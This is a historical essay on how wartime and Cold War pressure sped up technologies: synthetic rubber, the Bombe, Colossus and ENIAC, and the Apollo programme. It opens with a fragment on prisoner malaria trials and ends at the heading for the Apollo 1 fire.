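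The Atlanta prisoners contributed nothing to the war effort against malaria, because researchers had settled the atabrine question before the first prisoner fell ill, and chloroquine came too late. The prisoners probably helped bring chloroquine into civilian use sooner, but the time saved came from infecting people on purpose, which researchers still do with free volunteers, whom they treat early. Using prisoners mainly made it easier to find healthy young men while the Army was drafting others.

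## Synthetic rubber in the United States, 1939–1945

In 1941 the United States used about 781,000 long tons (2,240 pounds each) of natural rubber, nearly all of it from Southeast Asia. About 70% went into tires. Japanese forces took Singapore in February 1942, and by April they had cut off almost all of the American supply. Alexander Field's *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (2026) puts the loss at 97%. The stockpile held 634,000 long tons, less than ten months' use at the 1941 rate. By 1945 a new government-owned synthetic rubber industry was making more rubber in a year than the country had used in 1941.

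### A German product with an American patent holder

Natural rubber consists of long, tangled chains of a small molecule called isoprene. The chains straighten when the rubber stretches and coil again afterward. Heating rubber with sulfur links neighboring chains, so a tire keeps its shape. Butadiene, a gas with slightly smaller molecules, can form similar chains. Buna-S, the most important synthetic rubber of the war, combines three parts of butadiene with one part of styrene, a liquid that factories already made in large quantities.

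Workers use pressure to keep the butadiene liquid and stir both ingredients into soapy water. The soap stops the droplets from merging, and a chemical starter makes chains begin to grow. This produces a milky liquid much like the sap of a rubber tree. Workers add acid and salt to make the rubber clump together, then wash and dry it.

The Soviet Union had been producing synthetic rubber on a large scale since the early 1930s, using butadiene made from grain alcohol. Chemists at I.G. Farben developed Buna-S around 1930, and from 1934 the Nazi government paid for its production to make Germany less dependent on imports. German use of synthetic rubber rose from 5,000 metric tons in 1938 to 90,000 in 1943, according to Robert Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), a study for the US Senate.

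Standard Oil of New Jersey held a share in the process. It had signed agreements with I.G. Farben in 1927 and 1929, mainly to get German methods for making more gasoline from crude oil. Each company promised to stay out of the other's main business. They put new processes for making chemicals from oil into a joint company, where the inventor received five eighths and the partner three eighths.

The exchange of research became unequal. I.G. Farben consulted the Nazi government before it made plans for the American market, and in 1940 it refused to tell Standard how its rubber plants worked, although Standard had shared its own research on another synthetic, butyl. One I.G. Farben director suggested selling the Buna process to the cartel that controlled natural rubber, which would have had a strong incentive to suppress it. When war broke out in September 1939, the companies split the patents,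 and Standard took the rights for the United States and the British and French empires, although it had never run the process on an industrial scale.

### Plans before Pearl Harbor

Frank Howard, who directed Standard's research, visited the military's Munitions Board in January 1939 and found no plan for losing the supply of natural rubber. Over the next four years the government set and abandoned a series of targets:

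| Date | Planned synthetic rubber capacity (tons a year) |
|---|---|
| July 1940 | 100,000 |
| November 1940 | 40,000 |
| February 1941 | Plan suspended |
| March 1941 | 10,000, with no butadiene plants |
| May 1941 | 40,000 |
| January 1942 | 400,000 |
| March 1942 | About 700,000 |
| September 1942 | About 1,100,000 |

Jesse Jones, a Houston businessman who ran the government's lending agencies, made the cuts of 1940 and 1941. He thought Japan was unlikely to cut off the rubber supply, and his deputy calculated that the stockpile would last three years. Jones opened one meeting with the companies by asking what they could do for about $30 million. The earlier target of 100,000 tons was set with little more rigor. Solo found that the committee behind it had added up the capacity each company volunteered to build.

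Jones was also slow to buy natural rubber. The United States had only 125,800 tons in stock at the end of 1939. It arranged to swap 500,000 bales of cotton for 90,000 tons of British rubber (*Functions of Rubber Reserve*, 1947), and in June 1940 it set up the Rubber Reserve Company to buy more. But Jones's agency would not pay more than 18.5 cents a pound. In the summer of 1941 the Navy wanted ships to unload in San Francisco so that they could return to Asia sooner. Jones refused to pay for the rail freight, so the ships went on through the Panama Canal to New York. When a fire destroyed more than 15,000 tons that October, he reportedly said it was a good thing the rubber was insured.

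On the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building a single butadiene plant.

### Government plants and shared patents

The government spent about $700 million on 51 plants and owned them all. Tire, oil and chemical companies built them and ran them for a fee. On December 19, 1941, the companies agreed to pool patents and technical information on Buna-S, which the government renamed GR-S. Similar agreements on butadiene and styrene followed within three months. The government paid no royalties on Buna-S itself, because Standard gave up its claims and officials seized I.G. Farben's.

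Pooling let construction begin before anyone had settled who owned what, but a company earned the same fee whether or not it improved its process. Solo thought this removed the financial reason to innovate. During the war, tire makers objected to "cold rubber", a better synthetic that chemists already knew about, because they would have had to adjust their machinery again. Keeping the existing rubber was probably the right choice in 1943, when the armed forces needed any usable rubber, but it became a weakness once the plants were running.

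Technical decisions were a bigger problem. Jones relied on one part-time adviser and on committees from the companies that stood to gain. In February 1942 the Soviet government offered to send experts, blueprints and production data, but the adviser shelved the offer.

### Alcohol or oil

Butadiene was the hardest ingredient to obtain, since it had no other commercial use and nobody in America had much experience making it. Standard planned to make it from butylene, a refinery gas. The alternative was industrial alcohol, which distillers could make from the government's huge stocks of surplus grain. The January 1942 plan called for 288,000 tons of butadiene a year, of which only 40,000 would come from alcohol.

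Senator Guy Gillette of Iowa, a grain state, accused the oil and alcohol companies of blocking the use of grain and held hearings from March to July 1942. By the end of May, alcohol's planned share had risen to about 220,000 tons. Jones, who told investigators he had believed "all you could do with alcohol was to drink it", gave the hearings all the credit for the increase.

Plants that made butadiene from alcohol were simpler and cheaper to build than those that made it from oil, and three large ones opened in 1943. The oil plants competed with the aviation gasoline program for butylene, pumps, valves and engineers, and the three largest started only in 1944. Alcohol supplied 82% of the butadiene in 1943 and 65% in 1944, when the alcohol plants ran at 164% of their rated capacity. Field doubts that the Normandy landings could have gone ahead in June 1944 without the alcohol plants.

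Solo concluded that nearly all the spending on oil-based butadiene was wasted for war purposes. This judgment relies heavily on hindsight, because nobody in 1942 could count on the alcohol plants exceeding their rated capacity by so much. Oil was also the cheaper raw material in the long run. Pursuing both routes at once was reasonable, as it was with the rival uranium plants. The mistake was to start with oil, the less proven route, and add alcohol, the simpler one, only after senators from farm states complained.

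### The Baruch report

In August 1942 President Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch to review the rubber program with James Conant and Karl Compton, the presidents of Harvard and MIT. They reported five weeks later. Baruch, Conant and Compton (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, compared supply and demand from July 1942 to the end of 1943:

| | Long tons |
|---|---|
| Natural rubber in stock | 578,000 |
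| Expected imports | 53,000 |
| Military and other essential demand, excluding tires for private cars | 842,000 |
| Deficit | 211,000 |

Only synthetic rubber could fill the gap. Meanwhile, Americans were wearing out the tires on their 27 million cars eight times as fast as they were replacing them. The committee wrote that the choice was "discomfort or defeat". It recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which would make tires last nearly 40% longer, and gasoline rationing in every state. The country had plenty of gasoline, but rationing it was the surest way to make people drive less.

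The committee blamed the delays on indecision and conflicts of authority, and asked for a single rubber administrator. It did not propose changing the manufacturing processes, even the doubtful ones, because changing them would have caused more delay. Roosevelt put William Jeffers, a railroad president, in charge that September.

### Output

Published figures for synthetic rubber differ, partly because some count only Buna-S and others count every type. PSLC, a teaching site on polymers, gives these figures for Buna-S alone:

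| Year | Buna-S (long tons) |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

Solo's Senate study gives almost the same figure for 1943, 181,470 tons, and a total of 217,235 tons for all synthetics that year. For 1945, ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives more than 830,000 metric tons of all types, or about 817,000 long tons. Output in 1941 was probably around 8,000 tons, mostly specialty rubbers. That estimate follows from the War Production Board's final report on rubber, *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs* (Wilson, 1945), which put synthetics at 1% of the rubber in American products that year.

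The 1943 output was a little over a third of the 596,000 tons the Baruch committee had called for. The committee had warned that supplies would run out if the plants made only 200,000 tons of Buna-S, and they made less. Supplies lasted because officials cut military allocations and exports, and because the Allies postponed the invasion of France from 1943 to 1944.

In 1944 synthetic rubber plants made more than manufacturers could use. Most products required a blend of synthetic and natural rubber, and large truck and aircraft tires often needed natural rubber alone. Experts had told the Baruch committee that natural rubber would make up at most 10% of the total, but Solo put the required share at about 30% by the end of the war. Blends also took up to a third more labor to process, which Field counts among the causes of a wartime fall in manufacturing productivity. Stocks of unused synthetic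 rubber more than doubled in the first half of 1944, while the stock of natural rubber fell to 93,650 tons by December. The War Production Board expected natural rubber to run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan.

### Triumph or famine

Most accounts treat the program as a triumph, as officials did at the time. Robert Wilson, the last wartime director of rubber programs, reported that synthetics had reached 85% of American rubber use in 1945 and that no military operation had been delayed for lack of rubber equipment. Field disputes the claim about military operations and calls the episode a famine that better planning could have prevented. He notes that in 1944 the Army stripped tires from vehicles in the United States and shipped them to Europe.

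Field argues that rubber shortages probably made an invasion in 1943 impossible. American consumption rose by about 222,000 tons between 1943 and 1944, which he takes as a rough measure of what the invasion required. Using up the entire stockpile of natural rubber would still have left a gap of about 83,000 tons. But Wilson's production table weakens this argument. Output of passenger car tires rose from 7.6 million to 18.8 million between those years, while output of truck and bus tires rose only from 12.9 million to 14.7 million. Much of the extra rubber therefore went into car tires, and the invasion needed less than Field assumes. Field also acknowledges that a shortage of landing craft was another obstacle.

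His case for stockpiling is better. He calculates that buying and storing enough natural rubber to replace all the wartime synthetic, 1.34 million tons, would have cost about $780 million, while building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost nearly $2.2 billion. This plan is too ambitious, since it implies a stockpile of almost two million tons, and purchases on that scale would surely have pushed the price above the 20 cents a pound he assumes. The plants also remained useful after the war. But in June 1941 officials had set a smaller target of 1.2 million tons. Reaching it would have taken another 566,000 tons, which would have cost about $250 million at 20 cents a pound. That additional rubber would have been more than twice the synthetic output of 1943, and factories could have used it without blending.

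Guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, was a less realistic option. In 1930, Army Major Dwight Eisenhower recommended subsidizing 400,000 acres of it, enough to produce about 71,000 tons of rubber a year. Field estimates that guayule planted from 1935 could have replaced a third of the synthetic rubber made during the war. But rubber was then extremely cheap, and few governments would have paid farmers to grow an expensive version during the Depression. Congress funded guayule in March 1942, too late for a plant that takes four years to mature, and farmers plowed most of it under.

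An earlier start on synthetic rubber would have helped too. In 1941 the companies estimated that substantial production would take 24 to 30 months. If Jones had let the 100,000-ton plan go ahead in November 1940, it could have yielded roughly 60,000 to 110,000 tons by the end of 1943, about the size of Field's gap. Engineers would also have found the faults in the processes sooner.

Admirers are right to praise the building program, which raised Buna-S output about 180-fold in two years. But as Field correctly argues, the emergency was largely avoidable, and the program delivered too little rubber in the year planners feared most.

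### Three dates and a likely speedup

German chemists first demonstrated Buna-S around 1930. The full-scale American program began in January 1942, and large-scale use followed in late 1943. The delay had more to do with price than with science. Standard tried to interest American tire makers in 1938 and 1939, but its rubber cost more per pound than natural rubber.

Without the war, a general-purpose synthetic rubber industry of this size would probably have appeared in the United States about ten years later. The government found no buyers for its plants just after the war and did not sell most of them to private companies until 1955. Even then, synthetic rubber had not replaced natural rubber in the most demanding uses. When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States rushed to stockpile natural rubber again, although it still owned the synthetic plants.

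## Codebreaking machines and the first electronic computers, 1938–1948

Popular accounts of the computer's origins often confuse three wartime machines. The Bombe and Colossus helped codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country estate northwest of London, read German messages. ENIAC was an American machine that the US Army ordered for artillery calculations.

| | Bombe | Colossus | ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
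| Main parts | Relays and rotating drums | About 1,600 vacuum tubes, later 2,400 | About 18,000 vacuum tubes |
| Task | Testing settings of the Enigma cipher machine | Counting patterns in Lorenz teleprinter messages | General arithmetic |
| Number built | Hundreds | 10 | 1 |
| First useful work | 1940 | February 1944 | Around December 1945 |

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. A vacuum tube (the British say "valve") can do the same job with no moving parts, thousands of times faster. In 1939 most engineers thought tubes burned out too often for anyone to rely on thousands of them at once.

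### Calculating machines before the war

Several people were building automatic calculators before any government urgently wanted one. In 1937 George Stibitz, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, wired telephone relays into a circuit that added binary numbers, and by 1940 the company was using a larger relay machine he had designed. Konrad Zuse finished his Z3 in Berlin in 1941. It also used relays, and it followed a program punched on film.

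John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, followed a small 1939 prototype with a machine that used about 300 vacuum tubes to solve systems of linear equations. It recorded intermediate results by burning marks in paper with sparks, which never worked reliably enough. The project stopped when Atanasoff left for war work at a Navy laboratory in 1942. The machine "spent the war abandoned in a basement", as Haigh and Priestley (2018) put it in *Colossus and Programmability*.

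Before the war, telephone engineers had the most experience with tubes. In 1934 Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, which ran the telephone system, used 3,000 to 4,000 of them in an experimental installation for connecting calls between exchanges (Copeland, 2004, *Colossus Origins and Originators*). He found that tubes lasted a long time if they were left on. But his installation had only three or four tubes on each of 1,000 lines, so a failure would have affected only one line, whereas one bad tube in a calculating machine can spoil the whole result.

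### The Bombe

An Enigma machine scrambled each letter through a set of rotors, and its operators changed the settings daily. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the machine's wiring in 1932 and in 1938 designed a device, the *bomba*, to search for the settings. Poland shared its results with Britain and France just before the war. The *bomba* depended on a German operating habit that could change at any time, so Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a different machine, the Bombe, for Bletchley Park. Codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, and the Bombe ran through the rotor positions, stopping at any consistent with the guess.

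The first prototype arrived in May 1940. Turing reportedly said that ten machines would be enough to keep Enigma broken, but the work took hundreds of machines and thousands of workers. Early in 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor, which made the search about fifty times longer.

Bletchley Park responded with two rival designs for a faster Bombe. One, Cobra, needed tubes to read its fast-spinning drums, and Flowers and the physicist Charles Wynn-Williams fought over whose circuit to use. Harold Keen, whose company made the original Bombes, kept to relays for the other. By August 1943 Welchman thought the arguments for tubes "very weak indeed" and recommended cutting the order for Cobras from 34 to 12 (Haigh and Priestley, 2020, *Contextualizing Colossus*). Keen's relay machines became the main British high-speed Bombe. Tubes could also do the job, as an American company showed by delivering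 121 Bombes from mid-1943, each with hundreds of tubes.

### How Colossus found a setting

Germany encrypted its highest-level army messages with a Lorenz cipher machine attached to a teleprinter. The teleprinter turned each character into five bits, each 0 or 1. The Lorenz machine generated a second stream of bits, the key, and added it to the message so that two equal bits gave 0 and two different bits gave 1. Adding the same key again restored the message, so the receiver needed only a machine with its twelve wheels in the same starting positions.

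In August 1941 a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters twice, with slight changes but the same cipher machine settings. John Tiltman, an army codebreaker, took ten days to separate the two texts, which revealed the key. From the key the mathematician Bill Tutte deduced how the machine's wheels worked, although nobody at Bletchley Park had seen the machine. The codebreakers still had to find the wheels' starting positions for every new message. Five of the wheels, the chi-wheels, had 22 million possible combinations of starting positions.

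In November 1942 Tutte found a way to work out the starting positions of two chi-wheels at a time. The wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were only 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations to try. His method combined two of the message's five bit streams into one, did the same with the output of the two wheels, and then marked where each combined stream changed, writing 1 if a bit differed from the one before it and 0 if it was the same. At the correct starting positions, the two lists of changes agreed slightly more often than they would by chance.

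Here is a simplified example with one wheel whose list of changes repeats every five bits, as 11010. The message's list is 0111100011. The codebreaker tries each starting point and counts the places where the two lists agree:

| Starting point | Wheel's list | Agreements out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1101011010 | 4 |
| 2 | 1010110101 | 4 |
| 3 | 0101101011 | 8 |
| 4 | 1011010110 | 4 |
| 5 | 0110101101 | 6 |

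The third starting point is the likeliest.

The method worked because of a flaw in the Lorenz machine. A second set of wheels, which should have hidden the output of the chi-wheels, often stood still, and a wheel that stands still produces no changes. According to Copeland, in *Colossus*, the list of changes from two of these wheels was about 70% zeros. The German text itself gave about 60% zeros, partly because operators habitually repeated certain characters. The message's list matches the chi-wheels' list wherever these two disturbances are both 0 or both 1, which happens with probability

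0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The correct position scores about 54% agreements, against 50% for a wrong one. (Copeland says the codebreakers looked for 55%.) In a message of 10,000 characters, 55% is 5,500 agreements. Wrong positions score about 5,000, typically give or take 50, so the right one is obvious. With 1,000 characters, the right one scores 550 and the highest-scoring of the 1,270 wrong positions would score about the same, which is why the codebreakers needed messages of roughly 1,000 characters or more.

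For a 10,000-character message, the search takes 1,271 passes through the text, or 12.7 million comparisons. A clerk making one comparison a second, eight hours a day, would need well over a year. Colossus read 5,000 characters a second from a loop of paper tape, so each pass took two seconds and the whole search took about 42 minutes. After Colossus found the chi-wheel positions, codebreakers usually worked out the other wheels by hand, and a separate machine decrypted the message and printed the German text.

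### From Heath Robinson to ten Colossi

In February 1943 Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, took charge of mechanizing Tutte's method, and Churchill's chief military adviser told the Post Office to provide whatever staff and materials it needed. The first machine read the message from one paper tape and the wheel patterns from another. Its users named it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions. Bletchley Park ordered 24 copies in May, a month before the prototype was assembled. The prototype handled a test message in June, but keeping two fast tapes in step was difficult, and the first two production machines did not arrive until November.

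Flowers had meanwhile proposed generating the wheel patterns inside the machine with tubes, which would remove the need for a second tape and let the remaining one run much faster. In most accounts, Bletchley Park rejected the idea and Flowers built Colossus anyway, in ten months of day-and-night work. Copeland bases this version on interviews with Flowers, some conducted more than fifty years after the events. Haigh and Priestley found memos from March 1943 in which Newman called the proposal "basically the right sort of approach" and welcomed work on both machines at once, with the simpler one as insurance. They think Flowers later confused this episode with his quarrel over the Bombes. The memos are better evidence than Flowers's later recollections, although Bletchley Park's surviving records do not mention the machine between April and October 1943.

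The build time is also disputed. Haigh and Priestley suspect that Colossus became the engineers' main job only around September. That would leave about four months for detailed design and construction, which was possible because the engineers had already developed the tape reader, counters and logic circuits for the Robinsons. Colossus passed its first trial on December 8, 1943, reached Bletchley Park on January 18, 1944, and did its first job on February 5. Many tubes failed at first, and a report of February 23 described the machine as "in continual repair". By March it was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Robinson.

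A second, improved Colossus was working by June. It tested five wheel positions on every pass of the tape. The Post Office had supplied ten machines by the end of the war. Its engineers saved time by specifying new circuits without building trial versions first. When one of them, Allen Coombs, suggested doing the same after the war, his superiors refused.

American codebreakers were just as eager for fast machines and had more money, but many of their machines failed. Before and during his first years as head of American war research, Vannevar Bush tried to build microfilm machines with graduate students, and Haigh and Priestley describe the results as a series of fiascos. A Navy machine, Amber, was supposed to test 335,000 characters a second but managed 800. The Army spent two years on a device much like Colossus, with fast counters and paper tape, and abandoned it because the electronics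 never worked reliably. Bell Laboratories could build reliable equipment, but its million-dollar machine for attacking Enigma accomplished little because the British would not share their methods while the engineers were designing it. By contrast, Flowers's engineers were used to building telephone equipment that ran for years unattended, and they worked directly with the people who understood the cipher.

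### ENIAC

Gunners need tables that show how to aim for each range, wind and type of shell. The US Army employed women with the job title "computer" to work out these tables on desk calculators. John Mauchly, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, proposed doing the arithmetic with vacuum tubes. He had seen Atanasoff's unfinished machine on a visit to him in Iowa in 1941.

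The Army signed a contract for ENIAC on June 5, 1943, according to Northwest Missouri State University. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 9th* dates the contract two months earlier and gives ENIAC's speed as 5,000 additions a second. The machine's final cost was about $486,000.

Reliability was the main worry with ENIAC because it had 18,000 tubes. If tubes lasted 10,000 hours on average, one would fail roughly every half hour. J. Presper Eckert, the chief engineer, ran the tubes well below their rated power to make them last. He had two of the machine's adding units working in July 1944, according to History of Information's *Key Events in the Development of the First General Purpose Electronic Digital Computer*.

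The Moore School finished ENIAC too late for the war. Its first real job, around the end of 1945, was a two-month calculation for the hydrogen bomb's design, according to EBSCO. The Army showed it to the public on February 14, 1946. After ENIAC moved to an Army proving ground in 1947, it was again so unreliable that it did little useful work for more than a year.

### Programs in memory

ENIAC could do almost any calculation, but its users had to set it up for each one by plugging in cables and turning switches. Its designers knew this was clumsy. The Army commissioned a successor, EDVAC, in the summer of 1944, and in the spring of 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann drafted a new design for it. The draft carried only his name, though it drew on discussions with Eckert and Mauchly.

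In a stored-program computer, instructions are numbers kept in the same memory as the data. One number might mean "add the contents of location 5 to the contents of location 6". The machine fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next. The user can give it a different job by loading different numbers, without rewiring it. Nearly all later computers work this way.

Computers still lacked a large, fast memory. ENIAC could hold only twenty numbers in its adding units. At the University of Manchester, where Newman had started a computing laboratory, Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn stored bits as spots of electric charge on a cathode-ray tube. Both had come from wartime radar research. On June 21, 1948, their small test machine, the Manchester Baby, became the first electronic computer to run a program from such a memory. That same year the Army converted ENIAC to follow coded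 instructions, but users set these on banks of switches. The historian Randell (2023) dates the first practical stored-program computer to 1949, when a machine at Cambridge went into service.

### What secrecy hid

Few people knew that Colossus existed. In June 1945 Newman proposed keeping two of the machines and reusing the counters and tape readers from the rest, which officials did. British intelligence later adapted those two to other work, and one may have run until about 1961.

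Colossus remained secret until the 1970s. Brian Randell, a computer scientist, began asking about it around 1972, and the engineers he wrote to replied in "very guarded terms", as he told Ward (2013), in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. The government released a photograph in 1975. Randell described the machine to a meeting of computer pioneers in 1976, Flowers published a technical account in 1983, and American documents released in 1996 showed exactly what Colossus was for, according to IEEE Spectrum's *UK Colossus Mark I First Started Cracking Wartime Codes 76 Years Ago*. Until these disclosures, ENIAC was credited as the first electronic computer. *Cryptography in a Quantum World* (2015) includes a computer scientist's recollection of learning as a child that ENIAC was the first, "when in fact it was the eleventh".

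It is very unlikely that giving the Colossi to scientists in 1945 would have brought the personal computer and the Internet a decade or more earlier, as Copeland has suggested it might. Colossus could not add two numbers, and its wheel circuits copied one German cipher machine. When the war ended, the United States turned down a Colossus but asked for a Robinson, which could compare any two tapes. The main thing outsiders could have learned from Colossus was that well over a thousand tubes could work together reliably, and ENIAC showed this publicly, on a larger scale, two years after Colossus started work. Newman and Turing also brought this knowledge to British computing, though they could not say where it came from. Secrecy probably delayed other engineers by two years at most, and it deprived Flowers of much of his reputation.

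### Did the war create the computer?

Historians disagree about whether Colossus was a computer. Haigh and Priestley, whose article on the question won a prize (Society for the History of Technology, 2019), say it was not, because it could only count and its users could not change the sequence of steps it followed. Randell, in *What does "programmable" mean?* (2015), stresses the machine's flexibility, since codebreakers also used it to find the pin patterns on the wheels, a very different task from its original one. Standard histories of computing give Colossus at most a sentence or two. Haigh and Priestley object to ranking early machines by "firsts" and credit the successes mainly to professional engineering.

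The basic ideas were older than the war programs. Stibitz, Zuse and Atanasoff had working machines or prototypes before the United States entered the war, and Flowers had used thousands of tubes in telephone equipment. But none of them had a sponsor who would pay for anything like ENIAC, which had about 60 times as many tubes as Atanasoff's machine. In peacetime, a customer with an ordinary calculating problem would have had little reason to spend half a million dollars on a machine that most engineers expected to break down constantly. However, the war also stopped Atanasoff's project and destroyed Zuse's machines.

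| | First demonstration | Start of full-scale program | First use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | June 1943 (Heath Robinson) | February 1943 | Mid-1944 |
| General-purpose electronic computer | 1939 (Atanasoff's prototype) | June 1943 (ENIAC) | Around December 1945, with one machine |

Colossus would not have been built without the war, because only wartime codebreakers needed it. A large general-purpose electronic computer would probably have appeared between 1948 and the early 1950s, so the war brought it forward by roughly two to six years. The lower figure assumes that Atanasoff or Mauchly would have found a patient sponsor soon after 1942. The stored-program design might have followed quickly in any case, because anyone who had to rewire a fast machine for every job would have noticed the problem it solved.

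## Sputnik and the Apollo moon landing, 1957–1972

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Less than twelve years later, on July 20, 1969, two American astronauts landed on the Moon. Apollo, the American moon program, was a response to a rival's success. The United States was not fighting the Soviet Union and had not lost any vital supply.

### The response to Sputnik

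Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms and did little except send out radio beeps, but the rocket that launched it was a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence had expected a launch, but the public was surprised. On December 6, the first American attempt to launch a satellite ended in an explosion on live television. An Army team under Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 for Germany, put the first American satellite into orbit on January 31, 1958.

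Congress founded the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) that July. In September it approved about $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, rose from $40 million to $134 million in a year. According to Astronomy magazine, high school science before the mid-1950s covered everyday topics like nutrition and how appliances work, while scientists wanted pupils to learn about experiments and data. Physicists at MIT had begun rewriting the high school physics course in 1956, so Sputnik's main effect on education was to increase funding for a reform that had already started.

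President Eisenhower was willing to fund a space program but not a race. NASA's research and development budget grew from $300 million to nearly $1 billion in three years (Seamans, 2005, *Project Apollo*). At a cabinet meeting in December 1960, Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager from 1960 to 1968, heard Eisenhower's science adviser estimate that landing people on the Moon would cost $26 billion to $38 billion. People in the room sighed, and Eisenhower asked what the best space program for $1 billion would be.

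### What NASA had in early 1961

By the time Eisenhower left office in January 1961, NASA had already started much of what Apollo would need. It was developing the F-1, a kerosene engine with 1.5 million pounds of thrust, and the J-2, a hydrogen engine with 200,000 pounds. Von Braun's team, now part of NASA, was building the first Saturn rocket. Seven astronauts were training for Project Mercury, which would put one person at a time into orbit. NASA had ordered robotic probes to photograph the Moon and land on it, and it already had a plan, called Apollo, to fly people around the Moon. On January 6 a group under George Low began working out how people might land there, and it reported a month later.

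The F-1 engine probably mattered most. NASA signed the F-1 contract in January 1959, but the engine was not ready to carry people until 1966, partly because its burning fuel tended to oscillate violently enough to destroy it. If NASA had started the F-1 only when President Kennedy announced the landing goal, 28 months later, the same pace of work would have delayed the landing to late 1971.

Kennedy was not enthusiastic about the space program when he took office. Ten days before his inauguration, his advisory committee on space called the human spaceflight program unsound and told him to be ready to cancel it. Then, on April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later, Cuban exiles backed by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs and were quickly defeated. Kennedy asked for a "space program which promises dramatic results in which we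 could win", as quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

Von Braun advised that a moon landing would suit this purpose. A landing would require a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet Union's best, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would matter much less. On May 25, when the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing "before this decade is out".

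An early draft of Kennedy's 1961 speech to Congress set a deadline of 1967 for a moon landing, because American officials thought the Soviet Union might attempt one that year. NASA's leaders asked for a looser date, and the final wording gave them until the end of 1969. Internally, they still planned to land about two years before the public deadline.

### One large ship or two small ones

Kennedy announced the goal before NASA knew how it would reach the Moon. Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon* describes three options. In direct ascent, a giant new rocket called Nova would launch a single ship, which would land on the Moon and fly home. NASA soon rejected this because Nova would take too long to develop. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, several smaller rockets would launch the parts or fuel for such a ship, and the crew would put it together near Earth. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main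 ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts to the surface and back.

The argument for the small lander was about weight. The Moon has no air for a parachute, so a ship has to burn fuel to land and then burn more to take off. The rocket equation gives the amount:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / u)

Here m₀ is the ship's mass before the engine fires, m₁ is its mass afterward, Δv is the change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. Flying from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes about 4 kilometers per second, and Apollo's engines expelled exhaust at about 3.05 kilometers per second. The ratio m₀/m₁ is e^1.31, or 3.7, so each metric ton that returns to orbit requires 3.7 metric tons at the start of the descent.

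The ship that took the Apollo 11 crew home weighed about 17 metric tons when it left lunar orbit. To take all of it to the surface and back, NASA would have needed about 63 metric tons in lunar orbit (17 × 3.7). Leaving it in orbit and adding a 15-ton lander took only 32. Both figures grow by about a third if they include the fuel for braking into lunar orbit, so the rocket would have had to send 84 metric tons toward the Moon for one large ship, or 43 for a ship and a lander. The Saturn V, the largest rocket NASA was building, could send just under 50. (Hydrogen fuel would have narrowed the gap, and heavier legs and tanks would have widened it.)

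The plan was dangerous because nobody had ever joined two spacecraft in orbit, and if the lander failed to meet the main ship, its crew would die a quarter of a million miles from Earth. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, spent more than a year arguing for the plan against managers who preferred to land the whole ship. NASA adopted it in July 1962. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still thought it was too risky, but Kennedy let NASA decide.

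NASA could compare the three systems without building all of them, because engineers could calculate the weights in advance. The builders of the atomic bomb had no way to calculate which method of separating uranium would work, so they had to pay for several.

NASA overlapped the stages of Apollo's development. By the end of 1961, it had chosen companies to build the Saturn V's three stages and the main Apollo spacecraft, although it had not settled on a route to the Moon. The command module, which carried the crew, then had to change. According to American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes*, it no longer had to land on the Moon, but it needed a way to dock with the lander and let two astronauts move between the two craft.

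### Testing the whole rocket and rehearsing in orbit

Von Braun's engineers had always tested a new rocket in steps, first flying the bottom stage with dummy stages on top and then adding working stages one at a time. George Mueller, who according to NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* was responsible for human spaceflight from 1963 to 1969, ordered them to fly all three working stages of the Saturn V on the first launch, with a spacecraft on top. This approach became known as all-up testing. NASA risked losing two expensive upper stages without testing them if the bottom stage failed, but it would save at least two launches, each of which took months to prepare, if everything worked.

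The first Saturn V flew on November 9, 1967, and everything worked. On the second flight, in April 1968, two engines of the middle stage shut down early and the top stage failed to restart. Engineers found the causes on the ground, and the third Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon that December. The sixth launched the first landing mission. All-up testing probably saved six months to a year.

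After Kennedy's speech, NASA added Project Gemini to practice for Apollo. Ten crews flew its two-person spacecraft, which could change its orbit, between March 1965 and November 1966, mostly while companies were still building the Apollo spacecraft. They learned to find and dock with another spacecraft, worked outside in spacesuits, and stayed up for as long as 14 days, well over the length of a trip to the Moon. Gemini cost $1.3 billion, about 5% of what Apollo cost.

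Robotic probes also resolved whether a lander would sink into deep dust, as some scientists had feared. NASA launched 21 robotic missions to the Moon in seven years, according to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026), and its first successful lander stood safely on the surface in June 1966.

NASA also changed the order of its flights. The lander was behind schedule in the summer of 1968, so managers decided to send Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without one. The crew tested navigation and communications at that distance several months earlier than planned.

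### The Apollo 1 fire

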